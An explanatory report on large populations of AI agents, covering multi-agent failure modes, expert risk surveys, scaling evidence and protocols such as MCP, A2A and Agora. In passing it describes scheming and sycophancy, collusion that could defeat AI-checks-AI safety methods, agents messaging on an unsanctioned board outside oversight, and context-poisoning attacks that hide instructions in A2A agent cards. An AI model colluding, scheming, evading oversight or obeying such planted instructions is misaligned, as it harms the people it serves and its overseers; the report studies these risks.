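# Large populations of AI agents: how they may communicate without human language, and the risks of their collective behaviour

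## What the question is and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model acts over many steps to complete a task, using tools such as a web browser and some form of memory. Companies have begun to run agents in groups of hundreds or thousands, and many researchers expect far larger populations, whose members will have different owners and interact faster than people can follow. How these agents will communicate is uncertain, because software does not have to use a human language. It is also uncertain whether a group of agents can do harm that testing each member separately would not reveal, and how anyone could oversee such a group.

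The subject is young. At the start of 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) still described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare, although some already traded million-dollar assets or recommended actions to military commanders. Hammond, Chan and colleagues criticised developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation when those systems would soon be interacting.

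### From a language model to an agent

Most of today's agents use large language models. These models process text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a 500-token answer takes 500 runs.

Between input and output, the model works only with numbers. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts it based on the tokens that came before. These lists are called hidden states, and in a large model each holds thousands of numbers. The model converts the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Picking a single token then discards most of the information in that hidden state, including how likely the other tokens were.

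The layers make their adjustments largely through attention, a procedure that sets how much each token so far counts for the current one. For every token, a layer computes three further lists, called the query, the key and the value. It gives token *i* a weight proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d), where q is the current token's query, kᵢ is the key of token *i*, and d is the length of these lists. It then adds up the values in those proportions. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again at each round. The cache is in effect a working record of everything the model has processed so far, in numbers that a different model cannot normally use without translation.

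Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This improves their answers because each token becomes input for later ones, which keeps intermediate results available. Supervisors can also read the chain of thought, but it does not always match the computation that produced the answer.

A language model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program runs it in a loop. The program supplies a task, carries out any commands in the model's output (search this site, run this code, send this message), appends the results to the text and runs the model again. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) associates agency with planning, memory, tool use, persistent identity and extended interaction. Hammond and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems,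 but concede that the boundary is not always clear. The loop exposes agents to one another because a message from another agent enters it as input, just as a search result does, and no human has to read the message first.

### Teams, open populations and separate copies

Because software is cheap to copy, a developer can train a model once and then run millions of instances of it. Hammond and colleagues consider this reason enough to treat systems of many agents as central to the future of AI. But a large number of agents is a population, in the sense that matters for collective behaviour, only if the agents can affect one another.

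The simplest case is a team, in which every agent works for the same principal, the person or organisation it acts for. A company might divide a large programming job among 200 agents because the parts have to be done at the same time, the whole is too complex for one agent, or the company wants the work to continue if any one agent fails. In an open population, the agents have many principals, and nobody chose all the members or can shut them all down. For example, a traveller's booking agent deals with the agents of hotels and airlines, and competes with other travellers' agents for the same room.

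The problem of collective behaviour arises only in teams and open populations, not among copies of a model that never interact. When a million people each consult their own instance of a chatbot, a flaw in the model may harm many of them at once. But one instance's mistake does not change what another instance does, so a tester can estimate the total harm by measuring the flaw in one copy and multiplying by the number of copies.

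Agents can interact without exchanging messages. Two pricing programs that watch each other's prices affect one another as surely as two that negotiate. Agents can also communicate when their designers did not intend them to. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board the previous month.

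### Ways to communicate other than in ordinary language

Language-model agents can write to one another in ordinary language, which a person can read. There are three alternatives:

- Designed formats are message layouts that engineers fix in advance as part of a protocol, an agreed set of rules for the form, order and meaning of messages.
- Invented languages are codes that agents develop through use and that nobody designed or taught them.
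- In latent communication, one model passes its hidden states or similar internal data, such as its key-value cache, to another in place of text.

Hammond and colleagues think safety-critical uses may need special protocols, which people could design or agents could invent. They add that in any medium, including ordinary language, the agents must connect messages to actions in the same way. Two agents with different tools might agree on every word of a plan and then do incompatible things.

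For an overseer, the alternatives to human language differ mainly in legibility, which is how well a human can understand a message. A message can be recorded without being legible. For example, a log of a million hidden states is a complete record but is almost unreadable.

### What "emergent" means

A property of a population is emergent if testing its members one at a time does not reveal it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses nearly the same standard, and lists collusion, cascading failures and information leaks as dynamics that single-agent safety evaluations cannot predict.

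In a small example, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle. They trained another copy on Indian conventions, under which drivers pull over to the left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Neither specialised model broke the rules it had learned, so testing either one alone against those rules would have missed the problem. The experimenters created the conflict deliberately, so the failure rate can't be used to estimate how often real agents would obstruct each other.

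An emergent failure can be predictable. Anyone who compared the two sets of driving rules could have foreseen the one in this example. Emergence does not require consciousness or intention, and drivers cause traffic jams without intending to. Some emergent properties are welcome, such as a convention that saves every member of a group time.

The term "emergence" is also used in other ways, which causes confusion. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish emergence that arises among interacting agents from emergence that arises between one agent and its tools and surroundings. Their examples of the single-agent kind include scheming, in which a model covertly works against its overseers, and sycophancy, in which it tells users what they want to hear. A tester can look for both in a single agent, but an information cascade needs several. In a cascade, agents take up a false belief because others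 appear to hold it, though each might never have spread it alone.

Collective agency is a much stronger notion than emergence. A population has it when it pursues a goal as a unit, dividing the work and adapting to obstacles. A traffic jam is emergent but has no goal, so evidence of emergence is not enough to show collective agency.

### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

The most widely used terms for what can go wrong come from Hammond and colleagues. They leave out any risk that a single AI system would pose in essentially the same way, and sort the rest by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree.

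Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective and still fail to achieve it, as the two driving models did. Conflict occurs when agents' objectives differ but overlap, and the outcome could have been better for one agent without being worse for another. This includes more than fighting. An AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later contributes to conflict, as do agents that exhaust a common resource. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time.

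Collusion is coordination among agents that benefits them or their principals but harms a party whose interests they were meant to respect. It is tacit if it arises without any agreement. The standard example is a market in which sellers' pricing agents keep prices high at customers' expense. Definitions written for humans tend to assume secrecy and an intent to do wrong. Hammond and colleagues do not require intent, because a pricing algorithm may learn that colluding is profitable, whatever its developer intended. They also doubt that the usual distinction between explicit and tacit collusion will apply to agents whose communication looks nothing like human communication. Outside markets, collusion could undermine several proposed safety methods that use one AI system to check another.

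Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. But conflict and collusion stem from what the agents are trying to achieve, so greater ability may make the results worse.

Besides the failure modes, there are seven risk factors, which are conditions that can cause a failure largely regardless of the agents' precise incentives. The list may be incomplete, and its entries overlap.

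| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | Bargainers who conceal what they would accept |
| Network effects | Small changes in the agents, or in who is connected to whom, greatly change the group's behaviour | An error that spreads from agent to agent |
| Selection pressures | Training, or users' choice among agents, favours undesirable behaviour | Competition that rewards aggressive agents |
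| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops | Trading programs that sell because others are selling |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or can make believable threats | Ransomware whose operator can guarantee to restore the data |
| Emergent agency | Harmless parts combine into a whole with new goals or abilities | A group that can do what no member can |
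| Multi-agent security | Systems of many agents open new routes of attack | Many agents attacking one target together |

### How experts rate the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts from 37 countries compared multi-agent risks with 23 other risks from AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see the panel's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Except when naming their top concerns, participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 109 people (40.1% of the panel) rated multi-agent risks.

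For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming that governments and organisations add no new safeguards, the experts' estimates put five risks highest in expected severity: dangerous capabilities (with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe), competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Multi-agent risks were not among them. Assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from multi-agent risks above 5% but no higher than 10%, while five other risks stayed above 10%.

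A chance of more than one in twenty is still very high for harm on that scale, but there are reasons to discount the estimate. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. The ratings also predate everything agents did in 2026.

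The ranking may partly reflect how the survey divided up the risks. One participant called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". If a thousand agents mounted a cyberattack together, an expert could reasonably have counted the damage under cyberattacks. For other participants, interaction among agents was the main fear. One worried less about a sudden leap by the first human-level AI than about many cooperating systems too fast for people to control. Another expected society to depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that nobody could turn them off to find out what had gone wrong.

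## The argument that there will be very many interacting agents

The expectation that agents will soon interact in very large numbers rests on four premises:

1. Once a developer has trained a model, another running copy costs only computing time.
2. Many agents can achieve more than one.
3. Agents that belong to different principals will meet.
4. People will leave the exchanges between agents because they slow them down.

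Cheap copies and productive teamwork would together give companies a reason to build large teams. Open populations need only cheap copies and owners who have business with one another, so evidence that teams are inefficient would not weaken that part of the forecast. The last premise concerns how fast the agents will interact and whether anyone will monitor them.

### What another copy costs

Capacity to run agents is growing faster than the raw computing power of the chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, written for the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, Li estimated that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. At that rate, capacity doubles about every five and a half months. Newer chips, which run agents more efficiently, account for most of the difference, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

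Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used hardware forecasts to estimate how many agents could run at once, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds an AI chip, limits how many chips the industry can make. Li and Bye therefore calculated how many top-end chips could be made with the memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027, and multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run. They estimated that the hardware could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models of late 2026, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

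Running day and night, the roughly 33 million to 167 million agents using top models would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Each agent would work 168 hours a week, roughly four times the 40 or so hours an employee works. This comparison doesn't account for the quality of the work.

These are estimates of what the hardware could run, and customers may not want that many agents. Li and Bye calculated that if a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenues would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if they kept growing fivefold each year. Li and Bye therefore leave open whether the build-out will end in a glut of agents.

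Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that a compute shortage is probably near for the long-running work that agents do. An agent's key-value cache grows as it reads and writes, so an agent with a long history takes up more of a chip's memory than a short chat does. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. That would change which models the agents run on more than how many agents there are.

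Counts of agents in use are much lower than these capacities. TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) gives 4.95 million active agents in China in 2026. The forecast in its headline implies growth of about 2.5 times a year, well below the recent growth in capacity. Any such count depends heavily on the definition of an active agent. Still, the premise that copies are cheap looks sound, provided that "cheap" means paying for computing time and not that copies are free.

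### Whether many agents achieve more than one

Two projects from September 2026 are the most striking evidence that using many agents helps. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Anthropic said that about 950 of its agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool.

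In both cases there is a dispute about how much the agents relied on human ideas or guidance. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre told CNN that people had probably guided the DNA search more than Anthropic suggested (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026). Neither project compared its agents with a single agent given the same computing time, so neither shows how much using many agents contributed.

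Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, using each model as a single agent and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the members worked without contact and a program joined their answers. In a centralised team, an orchestrator agent divided the work and checked the results. Members of a decentralised team all debated with one another, and a hybrid team had an orchestrator plus some direct contact between members. One model became unavailable for two of the task sets, which left 260 combinations. The prompts, tools and total computing budget stayed the same, so each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

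| Task set | What the agents had to do | Teams' average score relative to a single agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Analyse companies at the level of a junior analyst | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find information spread across websites | −35% to +9% |
| WorkBench | Carry out common office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Administer computers by typed command | −19% (centralised) to +2% (independent) |
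| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft | Make objects in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Much of the spread is explained by how the steps of a task depend on each other. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it builds on are finished. If 100 steps form a single chain, a second agent has nothing to do, but if they form 50 short chains, 50 agents can work at once. The financial tasks resembled the second case, because several agents could examine different sources in parallel while a lone agent went through them in turn. Minecraft crafting was closer to a single chain. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave one member the recipe and another the inventory, which every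 member could already see, and used much of its budget on messages about them.

Teams also helped less when a single agent was already good. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model of their results, adding agents tended to lower performance once a lone agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in scores, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back to test it. The experiment used AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer ones have since surpassed. If the 45% pattern persists as models improve, teams will no longer help with many of today's tasks, only with harder ones.

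Comparing teams with single agents at equal budgets is a fair test of efficiency, but an owner may be willing to pay more to finish sooner. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) reports an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which a team of four agents used about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Each member of the team used only about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could in theory finish in half the time.

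Ord estimates that ten times as many agents working in parallel are worth only three to five times as much. If *n* agents are worth *n*^λ times as much as one, this puts λ between about 0.48 and 0.70, whereas perfect scaling would mean λ = 1. Economists call the shortfall in human research "stepping on toes", because people who work on the same thing duplicate and obstruct one another's work.

Going from one agent to 10,000 is four tenfold increases. On Ord's figures, this gives a gain of between 3⁴ and 5⁴, or 81 to 625 times. The 88 hours that OpenAI's agents spent on the Navier–Stokes problem would then equal between ten months and six years of work by a single agent, though they used about a hundred years of agent time. This is only an illustration, because the same λ may not hold for so large a team, but it shows how a very wasteful team can still be worth running.

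Coordination can also take more tokens as a team grows. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026) studied agents building applications and found that the tokens used per agent fell until a team had about eight members and then rose, while total use kept growing. The best team size may therefore be far smaller for work whose parts must fit together than for searching a database, where agents can mostly work independently.

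Dividing information among agents can also make their decisions worse. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which four agents had to choose between options. The facts they all held pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few agents held the facts that pointed to the right one. With most model families, groups chose correctly after discussion in 17% to 36% of runs, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 reached about 85%, so the weakness isn't common to all models. A company can often avoid the problem by giving one agent all the information, but competing companies can't, because they won't share their private information.

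There is more disagreement about whether extra agents solve harder problems or only finish the same ones sooner. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, accepts that they add speed but argues that their help with harder problems shrinks quickly and may stop. Naam points out that, per researcher, OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. But experiments also need chips, so a hardware shortage could produce the same pattern. Ord also finds diminishing returns, but had hoped they would be steeper. In Clark's account, the returns remain large enough that teams of agents could make runaway improvement of AI by AI more likely.

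Naam concedes that experimental data is limited. The evidence so far supports large teams where work splits into separate parts or where speed is worth a high price, but it gives little reason to expect them for everything.

### Agents that belong to different principals

Open populations arise more simply, because the agents' owners already deal with one another. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect a company's agents to meet those of its partners, customers and suppliers as all of them adopt the technology. They say some agents already deal with unknown parties on the open internet.

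Besides teams run by one organisation, Reid and colleagues describe two settings, which differ in how much common governance is guaranteed. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and agree on its rules. In open environments, agents use public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. In both settings, interactions between different companies' agents can cause a failure that no single company can correct.

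Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect agents to form their own economic layer, where they trade and coordinate at a scale and speed beyond direct human oversight. They classify such economies by whether people designed them or they arose unplanned, and by how freely effects pass between them and the human economy. An economy confined to a closed simulation, for example, could crash without hurting anyone. Tomašev and colleagues think current trends lead to a vast unplanned economy with few barriers between it and the human one, and they propose designing agent markets deliberately before that happens.

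Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, was an early test of what happens when agents with many owners share a space. It resembled the discussion site Reddit, except that people were supposed to read while agents posted. Within days it listed about 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz, which found the site's database unprotected, traced them to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Wiz also found that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI model or a person using a simple script.

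Far fewer agents took part in Moltbook than had registered, and they interacted little. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, David Holtz (2026) found about 6,000 active agents in the platform's first three and a half days. More than nine in ten comments received no reply, and about a third of messages were exact copies of a few templates.

People also steered much of what attracted attention. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used the timing of posts to separate agents acting on their own from agents that people were prompting. The software behind most accounts activated each agent at regular intervals, and human prompting disrupted that pattern. None of the viral episodes Li traced, which included agents appearing to found religions or declare hostility to humanity, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

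Moltbook showed how easily agents belonging to thousands of different owners can enter one space. It was a poor test of an agent economy, because its members had nothing to buy, sell or agree on. They therefore had less reason to read replies than an agent trying to book a hotel room would.

### Possible pairs and actual links

The number of possible relationships grows much faster than the number of agents. Each of *n* agents could pair with *n* − 1 others, but multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Doubling a large population therefore roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Ten agents could form 45 pairs, the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on the unsanctioned message board could have formed 719,400, and 10,000 agents could form about 50 million.

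Real networks use a tiny fraction of these links, mainly because reading messages takes computing time. If each of 10,000 agents sent every other agent a message of only 100 tokens, each would have to read about a million tokens, or several novels' worth of text. Most of it would be useless, because a traveller's booking agent, for example, has no reason to contact most of the world's hotels.

Engineers therefore connect agents through intermediaries. If 10,000 agents report to one orchestrator, they need 10,000 links instead of 50 million. The saving appears only in large groups. Three agents that all talk to one another have three links, the same number as three agents reporting to an orchestrator. In the teams that Kim and colleagues tested, the two designs had similar coordination overheads relative to a single agent, at 263% for debate among all members and 285% for an orchestrator.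 Combining the two raised the overhead to 515%.

A shared message board also reduces the number of links, because an agent can post once for any number of readers. Even with few links, any agent is two steps from any other through a board or an orchestrator, so a useful discovery or a mistake can reach all of them quickly.

### Whether people will leave the exchange

Even a sparse network can produce more messages than people can read. If 1,000 agents each send one message a minute and a reader needs 30 seconds for each, checking them all takes 500 people working without a break. Competition also pushes people to let agents act without approval, because a traveller who insists on approving every step may lose the last room to someone whose agent can book it at once. Software already makes most individual stock trades without human approval, and this has occasionally led to crashes that unfold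 faster than anyone can react.

However, whether a person must approve an agent's actions is a choice. Reid and colleagues note that the program surrounding a model can include checkpoints where the agent must wait for approval. They add that many uses require an agent to succeed consistently, not just in most trials, and that unreliability makes organisations more cautious about deploying agents. Agents are unusually well suited to software work because a program can test the result and errors show up quickly. In law, a qualified person has to judge the work, so removing that person to save time would mean giving up the check.

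Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case for slow change in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to be transformative and its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. If they are right, a company that could let its agents negotiate unsupervised may still take years to change its contracts, procedures and lines of responsibility.

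Their argument is mostly relevant to when people will step back, and it is stronger for some organisations than for others. An established bank or hospital has old procedures to change, whereas a start-up built around agents has few. The leading AI developers are also likely to move early, because much of their work is software and their staff know the tools. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

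Outsiders can see little of how closely developers supervise this activity. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee the agents' actions, and it gives a first set of figures for Anthropic. Such figures could show whether people are choosing to withdraw from the exchange. They would help less in a case like the OpenAI agents' message board, where no one had planned for the agents to exchange messages.

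## Designed protocols for machines to talk to machines

When engineers do plan for agents to exchange messages, they need a protocol. Email and websites already depend on such rules, but agents need more of them, because an agent may have to find a stranger, hire it and hold it to a price. Suppose a shop's agent wants a courier's agent to deliver a parcel. The two have six matters to settle:

| Layer | What the agents must settle | In the delivery |
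|---|---|---|
| Discovery | How one agent finds another and learns what it can do | Which couriers serve the town |
| Identity and authority | Whom the other agent acts for, and what it may do on their behalf | Whether the shop lets its agent spend the money |
| Transport | How the message travels | Over the web, by email or as sound |
| Format | How the message is laid out | Where the address ends and the date begins |
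| Meaning | What the words and fields refer to | Whether "delivered" includes leaving the parcel on the doorstep |
| Commitment | Which messages bind the principals | Whether "12 euros" is an estimate or an offer |

*Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a comparison of 18 agent protocols, found that most have fairly mature methods for carrying messages. Only a few gave agents explicit ways to ask for clarification, check that they share the same context or verify what they receive. The rest left this to application developers.

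### Speech acts and the trouble with shared meanings

In the 1990s, researchers tried to standardise what agents' messages mean and what they commit the sender to. Their two main languages were the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) and FIPA-ACL, the agent communication language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body. Both drew on speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats speaking as a way of acting. For example, a person who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying it.

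*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that these languages gave every message a performative, a label such as "inform", "request", "agree" or "propose" that marks what the message does. The courier's program did not have to work out whether "the parcel is ready at three" was news or an instruction. Performatives also fit into sequences, such as a proposal followed by an acceptance or a rejection, so a program could keep track of what the two sides had agreed.

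The label did not describe the message's content, however. To interpret the content, the agents needed the same ontology, a formal list of the concepts in a subject and how they relate. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a message stating that the temperature is 38°C. A developer has to program each agent to interpret both "temperature" and "Celsius". Every new subject needs more of this work, and companies whose systems use different concepts have to agree on one set.

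Another difficulty was that FIPA defined the performatives partly by the sender's state of mind. To "inform" another agent of something, the sender had to believe it and intend the receiver to believe it too, and nobody else could check either condition. In *A social semantics for agent communication languages* (2000), the computer scientist Munindar Singh therefore proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. If accepting a price commits the buyer to pay it, any observer can see whether the buyer kept the commitment.

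Language models have eased the problem of vocabulary, since they can usually interpret a phrase or field name that nobody programmed them to handle. Designers of newer protocols can therefore standardise the message envelope and leave much of the meaning to the model. This brings back ambiguity, because a model that receives "38" without a unit has to guess the unit. Language models also do not settle which messages bind their principals.

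### How an agent uses a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises how agents use tools and data sources. Without a common standard, a developer has to write a separate connection for each one an agent consults, such as a calendar, a database or a customer file.

Under MCP, the owner of a database runs a server that provides a list of tools, with each tool's description and inputs. The software around the agent adds this list to the model's input. When the model's output calls for a tool, the software sends the server a request in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. In a sample request from Model Context Protocol (2026), the software calls the tool "search" with the query "otters". The server runs the search and returns the results.

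The version released in July 2026 makes it easier for very large numbers of agents to use the same tool. Previously, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes, a server could open a session with an agent, and a later request failed if it reached a machine that had no record of the session. Now each request includes everything the server needs to process it, so any of the server's identical machines can answer. The tool's name also appears outside the body of the message, so a company can count or block calls to a tool without reading the body. If a tool needs a person's confirmation, for example before deleting data, the server asks for it and the agent's software repeats the request with the answer attached.

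### How one agent hires another

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. According to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), an agent will often accept a job through A2A and call tools through MCP to carry it out. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says that agents can cooperate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations".

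With A2A, the shop's agent could book its delivery as follows:

1. The shop's agent downloads the courier's agent card, a JSON file that A2A agents publish at a standard location on their websites. The card gives the agent's name, its skills, the addresses at which it accepts messages and the kind of login it requires.
2. The shop's agent checks the card's digital signature, if there is one. It then picks the first connection method on the card that it supports.
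3. It logs in and sends a message that states which version of A2A it is using. The message can contain text, files or structured data, so the request itself may be an ordinary English sentence.
4. The courier's agent can answer at once. For longer work, it creates a task with its own identifier and marks it "submitted", then "working". The shop's agent can ask for updates, keep a connection open to receive them or register an address for them.
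5. If the courier's agent needs to know whether the parcel is fragile, it changes the task to "input required" and waits. If it needs a credential or an approval, it uses "authorisation required".
6. Once it has booked a van, it returns an artifact, A2A's term for the product of a task. Here this is a confirmation with a tracking number. It then marks the task "completed". A task can also end as failed, cancelled or rejected, and in every case it then accepts no further messages.

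A log of this exchange would record what the shop's agent asked for and what it received, but not why the courier's agent chose one van over another, because that reasoning stays inside the courier's system.

The steps specify transport and format in detail but cover the other layers only in part. An agent that already knows which company to ask can find its card at the standard location, but A2A has no standard registry for finding couriers. Ghumare adds that a skill consists only of a name, some tags and examples, so deciding whether "local logistics" includes moving a piano still takes a language model or a hand-written rule. A2A also does not cover payment. The "completed" status records what the courier's agent reported, and the protocol does not determine whether the shop owes money or what happens if the van never comes. Developers can add extensions, but *Governance Gaps in Agent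 Interoperability Protocols* (2026) found that none of the four official examples addressed governance.

Identity is a weak point as well. A signature proves that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a key signed it, but not that the key holder is honest. The security company Palo Alto Networks has described two attacks that use cards. In shadowing, the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that work goes to the attacker. In context poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions. The card's text becomes part of the model's input, so the model may follow those instructions.

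Long chains of agents make it harder to tell who authorised what. If the courier's agent hires a subcontractor that needs approval, the request can pass back up the chain to the shop. But every agent in between could read a password sent back along the chain, so Ghumare advises sending credentials through a separate channel. Engineers at the data company Eon report in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol carried neither the identity of the person asking nor enough about an answer's sources for someone else to check it, but they would choose A2A again. Reid and colleagues list identity standards for agents among the missing foundations of oversight.

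### Who runs the protocols and who uses them

MCP and A2A now both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which began in December 2025 as part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Anthropic contributed MCP at the launch. Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol, which revived the performatives of the 1990s, merged into A2A that August. A2A moved to the new foundation in August 2026. By October, the foundation had 305 member organisations (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Shared ownership makes it harder for one company to change the rules in its own favour, but no central operator admits agents to A2A or expels them.

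MCP appears to be much more widely used. Its main software kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, though this overstates the number of users because automated systems download the same kit again each time they rebuild a program. A better sign of actual use is that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries handled each month by Honeycomb, a company whose customers use it to examine how their software is running.

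Support for A2A is better documented than its use. *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) reports more than 150 backers and mentions production use in supply chains and financial services. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built support for it into their cloud platforms. But in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, Dougherty (2026), a developer who favours the protocol, wrote in September that usage remained low and that state-of-the-art multi-agent work still took place on a single machine.

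*A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a rough count by the catalogue site APIs.io, lists 421 providers in the site's network that publish an agent card and rates 258 of the cards, or 61%, as well formed. The true share may be higher, because the catalogue marks the field name "supportedInterfaces" as wrong, while Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, and Ghumare both give it as correct in version 1.0. The count also misses agents that companies use only internally. Even so, a few hundred public cards suggest that the open population of agents that hire one another is still small. Most large groups of agents today are teams with one principal, which has little need for a common standard because it controls both ends of every conversation.

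### Agora: agents that agree on their own formats

MCP and A2A fix the envelope in advance. Agora, the system that Marro and colleagues built, lets agents begin in natural language and work out a compact format for requests they make often. It is a response to what they call the Agent Communication Trilemma, the difficulty of achieving three properties at once:

- Versatility means that agents can exchange many kinds of messages in many formats.
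- Efficiency means that running the agents and sending the messages costs little.
- Portability means that as many agents as possible can support the protocol with little programming.

Natural language is versatile, and any language model can use it without further programming. But it takes a lot of computation, because a large model has to run to write each message and again to read it. Fixed formats take much less. The one British banks use to share account data, for example, uses well-known concepts that developers can easily implement, but it can express only banking information. Rich ontologies cover almost any subject but require much more programming.

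Agora lets agents communicate differently depending on how common a request is. For very common requests, agents use established formats and programs written by people. For moderately common ones, they use structured messages and write their own programs to handle them. They use natural language for rare requests and when a program fails.

When two agents agree on a format, they record it in a protocol document, a plain-text description of what each side sends and what it means. They identify the document by its hash, a short string computed from the text, which changes if anyone alters the text. Each later message contains the request, the hash and a list of places to download the document. A receiver that lacks the document can download it and check it against the hash. If the receiver has already written a program for that format, it can answer without running a language model. Agents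 that have never communicated before can also reuse a document that others negotiated, and no central authority has to approve it.

In a small demonstration, an agent that managed bookings for guided tours in London regularly asked a weather agent for forecasts. After a short negotiation, they agreed that each request would contain a location and a date. The reply would give the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and the conditions, which had to be "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" or "snowy". This format made the units clear, but it had no option for other conditions, such as fog.

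Negotiating the format and writing the programs cost 4.3 cents in model fees, while an average exchange in natural language cost 2.0 cents, so the agreement paid for itself by the third exchange. Because all these costs are model fees, a general fall in prices would shrink the saving but leave the break-even point about the same.

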